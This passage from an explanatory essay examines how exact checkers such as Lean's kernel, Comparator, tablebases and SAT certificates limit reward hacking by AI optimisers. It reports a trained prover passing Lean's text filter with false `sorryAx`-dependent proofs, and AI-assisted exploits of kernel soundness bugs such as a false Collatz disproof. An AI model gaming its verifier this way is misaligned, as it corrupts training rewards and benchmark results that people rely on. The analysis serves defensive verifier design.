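The outer layers can fail even when the kernel works correctly. The kernel correctly accepts a proof that depends on `sorryAx`, because `sorryAx` is an axiom from which any theorem follows. Another layer has to detect the axiom and reject the proof.

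### A prover that got past the text filter

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) combines a learned critic with Lean's proof checks in a tree search. Each node is a step of a proof plan written in English. In each of four rounds, the search picks a promising node and a language model proposes four next steps. The same model, acting as critic, rates each step five times, and the average becomes a score between 0 and 1. The model then writes several complete Lean proofs that follow the plan so far, and the share that pass the check gives a second score between 0 and 1. The search adds the two scores and backs up the averages as usual.

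This adds the critic score and the fraction of accepted proofs with equal weight, so a step without an accepted proof can outscore one with a proof. A step with a critic score of 0.9 and no accepted proof gets 0.9, while a step with a critic score of 0.3 and one accepted proof out of two gets 0.8. But a theorem counts as solved only if Lean accepts a proof of it, whatever its steps' critic scores.

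The table shows success rates on MiniF2F, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.7 points. Plain sampling means writing the same number of proofs without search.

| Prover | Attempts per theorem | Plain sampling | Search with critic only | Search with critic and Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 32 | 75.2% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 64 | 76.3% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
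| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 32 | 82.4% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 64 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 85.6% |

With the critic alone, the search did slightly worse than no search. Adding Lean's verdict made it better than plain sampling for both provers. The results also depended on which model was the critic. The Goedel prover's success rate with 32 attempts rose from 84.2% to 86.1% when the DeepSeek model rated its steps, but fell to 82.7% when a third model, Kimina, rated them.

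It is unclear how Lean's verdict produced its gain. Every attempt is a proof of the whole theorem, so the second score stays at zero until an attempt passes, which solves the theorem. Before then, the second score adds no information to the critic's, so the gain may come from some other difference between the two set-ups.

Vamshi and Yang also ran the provers on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from an undergraduate competition, and some of the DeepSeek prover's results there were false. They had Lean list the axioms that each compiled proof depended on and removed the proofs that depended on `sorryAx`.

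| DeepSeek prover on PutnamBench | Attempts per theorem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

The false solutions used a tactic that, under certain conditions, leaves a goal unproved without the usual visible `sorry`. The server reported that the file had compiled, and the text filter found nothing. DeepSeek's developers had already reported that their model exploited this fault in Lean 4.9.0, and Vamshi and Yang found that it still worked in Lean 4.15.0.

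The audit reversed the ranking of the two provers. With tree search, the DeepSeek prover had appeared to beat the Goedel prover 27 to 26 with 32 attempts and 44 to 36 with 128. After the audit, it lost 16 to 26 and 25 to 36. None of the Goedel prover's or Kimina's solutions depended on `sorryAx`. The DeepSeek prover's solutions on MiniF2F and on two sets of physics problems also passed, which fits the clean result for its MiniF2F proofs in the *ProofGate* audit.

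Tree search produced more false solutions than plain sampling (11 against 4 and 19 against 8), but Vamshi and Yang do not attribute this difference to the search, which they suggest could bring out more of a behaviour the model already has. The PutnamBench figures come from a single run, and the shares removed are broadly similar for the two methods.

A system can fix this class of fault by running one extra command to list the axioms each proof uses, instead of searching the proof's text.

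### Disagreements between the compiler and the logic

A proof's axiom list also shows whether it relied on native evaluation, which runs compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme kind of input, the function's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results. This contradiction let the security company "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor marked the proof as checked.

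Native evaluation had added an axiom that the compiled result was correct, so the kernel was not at fault. That axiom appeared in the list. Lean's developers fixed a related memory fault about three hours after the report and the disagreement within five days.

A system can avoid such faults by allowing only the three standard axioms, but this rules out some useful tactics that rely on native evaluation for long calculations. The Lean Language Reference describes well-reviewed tactics of this kind as generally trustworthy, but warns against unrestricted use. Many library functions have a separate compiled version, and each of these becomes part of the trusted base.

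### Rechecking a proof away from the code that built it

Reading the axiom list is enough if the file contains only an honest attempt at a proof. But a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. They can redefine Lean's notation, change how Lean interprets a theorem or write to the disk. If a metaprogram has tampered with the Lean session, the axiom list from that session may be wrong.

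The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, which is a sensible precaution when an optimiser selects any proof that passes the checker.

The tool lean4checker gives some protection by running the stored results of a build through the kernel again in a separate process. This catches a metaprogram that has added a theorem without having it checked. But lean4checker relies on the stored files having a valid format, and an attacker could craft one that doesn't. Building a malicious source file can also compromise the computer before the check begins.

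Comparator addresses both problems. A trusted person writes a file with the theorem's statement and no proof. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the program then does the following:

1. It builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the submission's code can change.
2. It exports the result as plain data, which contains no code to run.
3. It confirms that the submission proves the trusted statement and that every definition in the statement is unchanged.
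4. It rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list.
5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel again, and through a second kernel if the user has turned on this option.

Users still have to trust the kernel, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. The documentation also warns them not to compile the submission beforehand, because the submission's code might alter the trusted file.

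Comparator is also less useful for tasks that ask for an answer as well as a proof. If the solver has to supply a definition, comparator can check its type but not whether it answers the question. For example, a solver asked whether a conjecture is true could give the conjecture itself as the answer and then prove the two equivalent. According to the documentation, another verifier, possibly a person, always has to check such definitions.

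Comparator is also quite new. In December 2025 Jason Rute described it on the Lean community's forum as "at best, in beta". By July 2026 Lean's developers were recommending it for checking proofs that might be dishonest. That month they fixed a kernel fault that Comparator could fail to catch.

### The kernel faults of 2026

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Lean had a very good record for a long time, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its entire release history. Other proof assistants had more trouble. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle.

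In 2026, people began to find these bugs with the help of AI models, including seven in Rocq's kernel. Patrick Hulin found one in Lean's kernel with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe the fix. Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a metaprogram could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

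Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for nearly a century. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language.

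On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reported it. The developers proposed a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When a file declares certain complicated data types, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. Some parameters disappeared during this step, so the kernel never checked them. The error was in the program, not in Lean's logic. Ordinary source code could not trigger it, because Lean's front end would have caught the invalid parameter first. But a metaprogram could send the declaration straight to the kernel, and Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 confirm that the exploit worked even through comparator.

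Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expected more such cases. In a security notice from Openwall (2026), he says that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". The developers then reviewed the kernel more widely. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one more possible case. Two of the five bugs affected users of comparator.

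Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another three faults, found using the company's internal models. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe the repairs:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions. It now stores each comparison separately.
- One of the kernel's tests returned "no" for a malformed term instead of rejecting it. It now rejects the term.
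- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory on a computer with at least 18 GB of free RAM. The runtime now prevents this.

The same release requires a newer version of the arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions can make Lean return wrong results in rare cases. It also makes the kernel check some of the rules it generates, which it previously accepted without checking.

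Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August. The number probably reflects closer scrutiny more than any decline in the quality of the code, but it also makes the earlier clean record less reassuring. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, all three faults Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly when a proof comes from an untrusted source.

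### Whether several kernels multiply safety

An obvious defence is to run each proof through several kernels. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists four, including the official one, and describes a website where anyone can submit another. According to Comparator's documentation, users who turn on the nanoda kernel have to assume only that at least one of nanoda and Lean's own kernel is correct.

Requiring two kernels to accept each proof could let far fewer accidental errors through. If each kernel wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, independently of the other, both would accept only one in a million. But an optimiser can keep searching for a bad proof that passes both kernels, and a single proof can exploit a different fault in each.

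That happened in the Collatz case. Nanoda checked the parameters that Lean's kernel had missed, but it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that triggered nanoda's bug in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Lean's bug was reported, so nanoda accepted the proof only in an outdated version. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

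The postmortem concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. This is reasonable, but before the nanoda fix the current versions of both kernels presumably had these bugs, so updating would not have helped.

The faults also overlap more than independent chance would suggest:

| Fault in Lean | Did the exploit also pass nanoda? | Did lean4lean have the fault? |
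|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (the Collatz case) | yes, through a separate bug in an older version | yes |
| Comparisons that depended on their order | no | not reported |
| Malformed term not rejected | yes | believed not |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | no | not reported |

Lean4lean is another kernel, written in Lean itself. It had the Collatz bug because its code for these data types is a port of the official kernel's code. Because Lean4lean is written in Lean, it also depends on Lean's runtime, so a fault there could affect it.

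A second kernel reduces risk less if it shares faults with the first. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each kernel has a 10% chance, on a given day, of containing an unfixed fault that an optimiser can exploit. If the faults are independent, there is a 1% chance that both kernels have one, so the second kernel cuts the risk to a tenth. If half of each kernel's risk comes from shared faults, the chance is about 5%, so the second kernel only halves the risk.

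A second check that differs more from the first could reduce the overlap. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has developed a program that translates complicated data types into simpler ones, and it caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the order-dependent comparisons. Other researchers are trying to prove that a kernel is correct. One such project, Lean4lean, is still unfinished for data types, the area where the Collatz bug was.

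### Expert review and automatic rewards

People can still catch a false proof after every kernel has accepted it. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, two practitioners of formal verification, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether this human review will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw can be a fault in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

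Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and AI companies have strong reasons to train on Lean. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks experts will expose them quickly because exploits are brittle. For example, when someone writes the invalid Collatz declaration as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the declaration reaches the kernel. Experts can also inspect the exported proof safely, since it is only data. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, which language models can now easily produce.

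Even if Thomas wins, the review he relies on is available only for the occasional famous result. During training, the model gets its reward before anyone has read the proof, so the automatic checks have to be enough.

In the clearest case so far of a trained prover exploiting its checker, the DeepSeek prover relied on an ordinary tactic and a weak text filter. The known kernel exploits needed far more unusual input, and people or AI agents mostly found them while looking for bugs. Max notes that some of OpenAI's reports might instead have come from models cheating in training, but nobody outside the company seems to know. Checking axioms and isolating submissions would not have stopped the Collatz proof, but for now developers have more to gain from these measures than from adding a third kernel.

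After fixing a fault, developers can run the repaired checker on every stored proof and withdraw the false ones, much as Vamshi and Yang did in their audit of the PutnamBench results. This fully corrects a benchmark score, but it doesn't undo the training of a model that was already rewarded for false proofs, because the model may have learned to write more of them.

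## Where exact oracles exist

Lean's developers could repair the kernel because a proof either follows the rules of Lean's logic or doesn't, so the repaired kernel had a right answer to return. Most things that learned scorers rate have no right answer, or none that a program can find.

An exact oracle needs a question whose answer is fixed by written rules, without anyone's judgement. It also needs a practical way to reach that answer. Sometimes the cases are few enough for a program to work through all of them, as in an endgame tablebase. Otherwise the answer has to come with a certificate, a piece of data that lets a program confirm it quickly. For example, 83 is a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, because a program can confirm with one division that 83 divides 8,051, even though finding 83 takes some searching.

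### Why a proof is a certificate and a won position usually has none

A formal proof is a certificate because a proof checker's kernel can check its inferences one at a time. The work of checking depends on the proof, not on how long it took to find or how many cases the theorem covers. For example, n² + n is even for every integer n, which is an infinite number of cases, but the proof takes one line: n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive integers is always even.

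"White wins from this position" is just as well specified, but proving it normally means finding an answer to everything Black might do. If White needs five moves and Black has 30 legal replies after each of the first four, there are 30⁴ lines to cover, or 810,000. If White needs twenty moves, there are about 10²⁸. Real wins often have fewer lines to cover, because checks leave Black few replies and many lines lead to the same position, but the number still grows exponentially.

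*Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) proves that chess generalized to boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete. *The Complexity of Go* (Robson, 1983) proves the same for Go under the basic ko rule, which forbids immediately retaking a single stone. No fast method can exist for either game, because it would give a fast method for every problem solvable in exponential time, which is impossible.

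This does not quite prove that short certificates are impossible. If every won position had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and EXPTIME would be the same, which hardly any complexity theorist believes but nobody has disproved. The theorems also concern boards of growing size, whereas ordinary chess is finite, so a complete table exists in principle. Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. At the 0.35 bits per position of the seven-piece Syzygy tables, the complete table would take about 2 × 10⁴³ bytes.

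Some positions have enough structure that a short argument can prove the result. Penrose's locked position is a draw because Black can't break White's wall of pawns as long as White leaves it in place and moves only the king. A person can check this without listing any lines. But somebody has to notice the structure, and some positions in a search may not have it.

### Games and parts of games

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used six-piece tablebases to study human mistakes because engines can't guarantee the best move. The tablebases let them label 24.6 million decisions from amateur games and 880,000 from top-level games as correct or wrong. They also point out that a tablebase rates two moves that keep the draw as equal, even when one sets the opponent a far harder problem. That rating is correct for perfect play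 but doesn't help someone trying to beat a fallible opponent.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play from the opening position. The proof combined endgame tables of up to ten pieces with a forward search from the start, and had to examine only around 10¹⁴ of the game's about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. It gives each side a strategy that never loses, but it doesn't give the value of positions that these strategies avoid. If a search reaches one of those positions with more than ten pieces on the board, there may be no exact value to look up.

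Connect Four has only about 4.5 × 10¹² positions. James Allen and Victor Allis independently showed in 1988 that the first player can force a win. Solvers can now evaluate any position, so Kong and colleagues could grade their program from the first move.

Go on the full board is far from being solved, but parts of a position can be settled exactly. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a chain, and the opponent captures it by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. *Life in the Game of Go* (Benson, 1976) gives an algorithm that finds chains the opponent can never capture, even if their owner passes on every turn.

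For Black, the program starts with all the black chains and all the regions that black stones enclose, which may contain white stones. A region is vital to a chain if every empty point in it is a liberty of that chain. The program repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Discard every chain that has fewer than two vital regions left.
2. Discard every region that borders a discarded chain.

The remaining chains are safe. To capture one, White would have to fill both of its vital regions, but filling the last point of either would leave White's stones there without liberties while the black chain still had some in the other.

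Benson's algorithm runs in a tiny fraction of a second and never labels a capturable chain as safe. But it leaves most living groups in real games undecided, because they survive only if their owner answers each threat. A Go program could use the algorithm's results to override the value network's estimates for particular chains, but it would still need the network to estimate who is winning.

### Formulas, circuits and programs

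A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula and looks for values of its variables that make it true. If it finds some, those values are the certificate, since anyone can substitute them into the formula to check the result. If there are none, a proof has to rule out every possible combination, and modern solvers produce one by recording each fact they derive.

No values of a and b satisfy all four of these conditions: a or b; a or not b; not a or b; not a or not b. A solver proving this might first derive that a is true. To check that step, a separate program supposes that a is false. The first condition then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false, so a must be true. But then the third condition forces b to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, so no values work. The checker only follows forced consequences like these, so it is much simpler than the solver.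 A bug in the solver can produce a proof that the checker rejects, but the checker won't accept a proof that a satisfiable formula is contradictory unless it has a fault too.

Each step of such a certificate takes little computation to check, but the whole certificate can be enormous. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gives a proof of about 200 terabytes that answers a question about colouring whole numbers.

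The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that no algorithm solves 3-SAT, a standard form of SAT, in less than exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof. According to Inc. Russia, the company published the argument along with a Lean version, and three complexity theorists, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, are coordinating the review. Even if the result holds up, an algorithm that takes less than exponential time can still be too slow to be practical.

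Chip designers use SAT solvers to compare circuits. They connect both designs to the same inputs, and the solver searches for an input on which any output differs. If it proves that none exists, the designs agree on every input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, too many to test individually. Some circuits, especially multipliers, are still too hard for general-purpose solvers.

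No general method can decide whether any two programs behave alike, because it would also solve Turing's halting problem. People can still prove that particular programs do. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. The proof doesn't show that the source program is correct, so a bug in the source carries over to the compiled code.

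Formal mathematics has the widest reach of these domains, because almost any precise claim can be written as a Lean statement. But its guarantee covers only statements that somebody has proved or refuted. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and can be listed by a program leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a refutation, so no amount of computing can extend the guarantee to every statement.

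### Checks that look exact

Four common checks are not oracles, for different reasons. People often treat them as oracles because they run automatically and return yes or no.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Each comparison is exact, but the tests cover only a handful of the inputs the code is supposed to handle. SWE-bench, a benchmark on which models repair faults in real software, relies on such tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) generated additional tests and found 345 wrong patches that had passed the original ones. A model trained against the original tests would have received full reward for each of these patches.

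Comparing a solution's final answer with a known one is exact and complete, but it doesn't establish whether the reasoning is correct, which is what most users want to know. *ProcessBench* showed that about half of the olympiad-level solutions with right answers contain a wrong step. Much of mathematics also has no final answer to compare. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review, unlike in short-answer mathematics.

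A physics simulator computes what its equations and step size imply, but its users want to know what would happen in the world. The two can differ greatly even for a weight on a frictionless spring. The simplest method moves the weight in short steps of h seconds, and each step multiplies the spring's energy by 1 + ω²h², where ω is how fast it oscillates. With ω = 1 and h = 0.01, the factor is 1.0001. After 10,000 steps, or 100 simulated seconds, the energy has grown by a factor of 2.7, though nothing has pushed the weight. Better methods greatly reduce this error, but an optimiser rewarded for speed will look for whatever error is left. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases of simulated creatures that evolved to exploit such errors.

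A language model acting as a judge is the furthest from an oracle. An instruction such as "decide whether this solution is rigorous" lets the model set the standard, and its verdict includes nothing a program could check. Even GPT-6 Astra missed at least one defect in about two thirds of the flawed formal statements that Feng and colleagues gave it.

A judge can provide some exact results if it has to supply certificates that a program can check. If it marks a general statement as false and gives a counterexample, a program can often test the counterexample, and then the judge's reliability no longer matters. This works for only some kinds of mistake, and nobody knows how to write a certificate for "this explanation is misleading".

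### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Only part of the collection came with Lean proofs, so the rest lacked an exact check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier and much smaller release, came with Lean proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

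The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and promises more formalisations as it obtains them. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

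Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. It also revised 14 more, correcting proofs and clarifying claims and hypotheses, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

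A kernel catches mistakes such as a wrong sign. Formalisation would also have exposed the dependence on an unproved result, because a Lean theorem has to include any such result as a hypothesis or an axiom, where a reader can find it.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection. This is a poor estimate of the error rate because it mostly reflects how much people had checked in the first days. Infobae's article, dated 29 November, still lists three withdrawals. It also cites Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof.

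The formalised part has also had some outside attention, though less than its importance warrants. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 families chosen for the prominence of their problems, and labelled 19 as having a formalised main result and five others as having only a companion result formalised. The formalised results include the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about approximate computation, but not the claimed proof that no algorithm can decide whether polynomial equations have rational solutions. For the Mahler conjectures, about the volumes of convex bodies, the Lean proof covers the symmetric case but not the general one. The repository's catalogue lists the formalisations' review status as "unchecked", and Xie compiled none of them, so these labels record only what the files are claimed to prove.

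*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compiled 96 of the projects to measure their proofs. Many of the proofs are padded. Stating the intermediate claims makes 40% of them larger than they would be if those claims were left out, compared with 13% in Mathlib. A kernel accepts padded proofs too, so the padding doesn't cast doubt on the theorems, but it does make the proofs harder for a person to learn from.

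OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, announced on 8 September, shows a different gap, between the paper and the Lean proof that came with it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem probably holds, but Lean never checked the argument in the paper.

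When a proof has no public certificate, people have to check it. OpenAI also announced in October that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

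The boundary will keep moving as OpenAI adds formalisations, and formalising a given result can be quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 for formalisation and verification. On these figures, a Lean proof of a major result adds about a fifth to the time spent finding it. Publishing so many results without one is therefore harder to excuse, although some areas of mathematics probably need far more groundwork in Lean's library first.

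### What a verdict costs

An endgame tablebase takes months or years to build, but looking up a result in it takes very little time. A proof checker has to run on every candidate. If every check used up the 15 seconds that Kim and Yun allowed for a whole proof, a training pass with 800,000 steps to check would take 12 million seconds of processor time, or about 3,300 hours. A thousand processor cores could finish that in an afternoon, but 15 seconds per position would be far too slow for a search that evaluates thousands of positions a second.

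The storage an oracle needs depends heavily on how much information it must provide. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the seven-piece tables then in existence took over 100 terabytes. Those were the Lomonosov tables, which store the distance to mate. Syzygy covers the same endings in 18.4 terabytes, over 80% less, partly because it stores only the distance to the next capture or pawn move. That is enough for an engine that only needs to preserve a win.

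The human work is the hardest to reduce, because somebody has to decide what the oracle should check. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C meets its specification. The proof took around 20 person-years, including the work of building tools for it. Language models can now do much of the proving, but they can't settle what the people who rely on the software want it to do.

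Mathematics now has the same division of labour. On Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation, comparator verifies submitted solutions automatically, while each new problem goes through careful review before it joins the benchmark. Venturim and colleagues expect this review to become the bottleneck as compilable Lean gets easier to produce.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) tries to reduce the work left to humans. It uses language models to translate a research paper into Lean, with one company's model writing the code and another's doing the final review. Its report links each Lean declaration to the matching statement in the paper and lists every condition the program had to add. The research paper's author then checks that each linked pair has the same meaning.

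## How much exploitation an anchor prevents

The argument that an exact oracle ends exploitation works only if its four premises hold without exception. Existing anchors satisfy them only partly, so a developer needs to know how much an anchor lowers the rate of false accepts, which are flawed candidates that the scoring system passes as good.

### False accepts and the size of the search

Suppose that each candidate has probability f of being a false accept, independently of the others. The chance that n candidates include at least one is

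1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Scoring system | f | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer alone | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| With a faultless anchor for 90% of cases | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| With an anchor that lowers f to one in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

An error-free anchor that covers 90% of cases only divides f by ten, because the learned scorer still judges the other 10%. Ten times as much search then restores the original 63%.

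An f of 0.1% is realistic even for a very strong scorer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) rotated and mirrored 200,000 chess positions without pawns. These changes cannot affect who is winning, but in 0.09% of the positions, Leela Chess Zero's evaluations of equivalent versions differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, so at least one evaluation was off by more than 0.25.

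Testing can't easily establish a much lower rate. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which looks for faults in verifiers before training starts, points out that a measured false-accept rate of zero applies only to the cases tested. If a verifier rejects all of 1,000 flawed test candidates, its true false-accept rate could still be about 0.3% (the 95% confidence bound). At that rate, another 1,000 flawed candidates would have a 95% chance of including at least one false accept. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests on the kind of candidates the optimiser will produce.

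The four premises can go into one formula for the false-accept rate that remains after adding an anchor:

(1 − c)f + c(sf + q + b)

Here c is the coverage. On covered cases, s is the share of the scorer's false accepts that survive because the system averages the two scores instead of letting the anchor override the scorer. The anchor wrongly passes a candidate with probability q because it checks something other than what its users meant, and with probability b because of a software fault.

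As an invented example, suppose that the anchor overrides the scorer (s = 0), f is 0.1%, c is 90%, q is 0.02% and b is one in a million. The remaining rate is 0.028%, so a batch of 1,000 candidates has about a 25% chance of including at least one false accept. Removing every software fault would hardly change that chance. Full coverage would lower it to 18%, and an anchor that always answered the right question would lower it to 10%. A more reliable kernel may therefore do little for a system that mistranslates its statements.

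### Resampling until the tests pass

A false accept does harm only if the optimiser picks it. Some systems keep sampling until a candidate passes a test, instead of ranking candidates. If f is the chance that an attempt is wrong and passes, and g is the chance that it is correct and passes, the first candidate to pass is wrong with probability f/(f + g). When f is 0.1%, this probability is 0.2% on a problem where g is 50%, but 91% on one where g is 0.01%. It doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so a larger budget cannot improve the accuracy of the answers that pass.

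Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments on over-optimisation could not measure such errors exactly, because the larger reward model that stood in for the truth was also a learned scorer and could share mistakes with the smaller ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used a more reliable reference in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write many solutions to each task in two programming benchmarks, accepted those that passed the original unit tests, and ran the accepted ones through much larger hidden test suites.

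Weaker models had more false accepts among their accepted solutions. Many of them could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false accept. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, and it could be zero for a weak model with a high penalty. Another attempt is worth making only while g is larger than f times the penalty. Easy tasks tend to pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where g is small.

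In their analysis, this limit does not apply to a proof checker because the checker has no false accepts, so a failed attempt only means drawing another sample. This holds if people have reviewed the formal statement and the checker has no exploitable fault.

### Errors that cluster

The formula 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ assumes independent candidates, but false accepts often concentrate on a few tasks with weak checks. *Checking the Checkers* cites an automated attacker that searched for wrong patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% after repeated attempts. If every attempt on every task had the same 18.4% chance, two attempts would have reached 33%.

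Partial coverage can be much more useful than the simple calculation suggests if false accepts are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose the average false-accept rate f is 0.1% because 1% of tasks have a rate of 10% and the rest have none. With 1,000 candidates per task, only 1% of tasks produce a false accept, compared with 63% if every task had the average rate. An anchor that covers just that 1% of tasks removes every false accept, while one that covers only the other 99% removes none.

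Clustering also weakens the case for combining several learned judges. The same review cites a finding that nine leading language-model judges share so many errors that together they are worth about two independent votes.

### An optimiser that leaves the covered region

Treating f as fixed also assumes that the optimiser won't drift towards cases the anchor doesn't cover. A chess engine with perfect seven-piece tables might have to choose among ten moves. Nine lead to exchanges after which the tables show a draw, so each scores 0. The tenth keeps twelve pieces on the board and loses, but the value network rates it at +0.4. The engine therefore plays the tenth move, the only one the tables don't cover, even though they cover 90% of the candidates.

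If the same thing happens at every turn, the engine never reaches a position in the tablebase, so making the tables more accurate or faster wouldn't help. The anchor contributes to the problem because it removes the inflation only from the scores of moves it covers, which makes the other moves look better by comparison. An opponent who knows about the weakness can cause this deliberately by refusing exchanges.

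A coverage figure measured in ordinary games may therefore be a poor guide to coverage once a search or an opponent has adapted. When all the candidates lie outside the covered region, the anchor no longer reduces f. The rate can rise above its original value if the optimiser also finds where the scorer's errors are. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one learned verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one.

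Partial coverage still helps if the optimiser tries few candidates and never learns from the verdicts. It also helps if uncovered candidates can't earn the full reward, as in PRoSFI, or if the covered region contains the errors the optimiser is most likely to find.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested which errors matter most. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. The model was small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible output.

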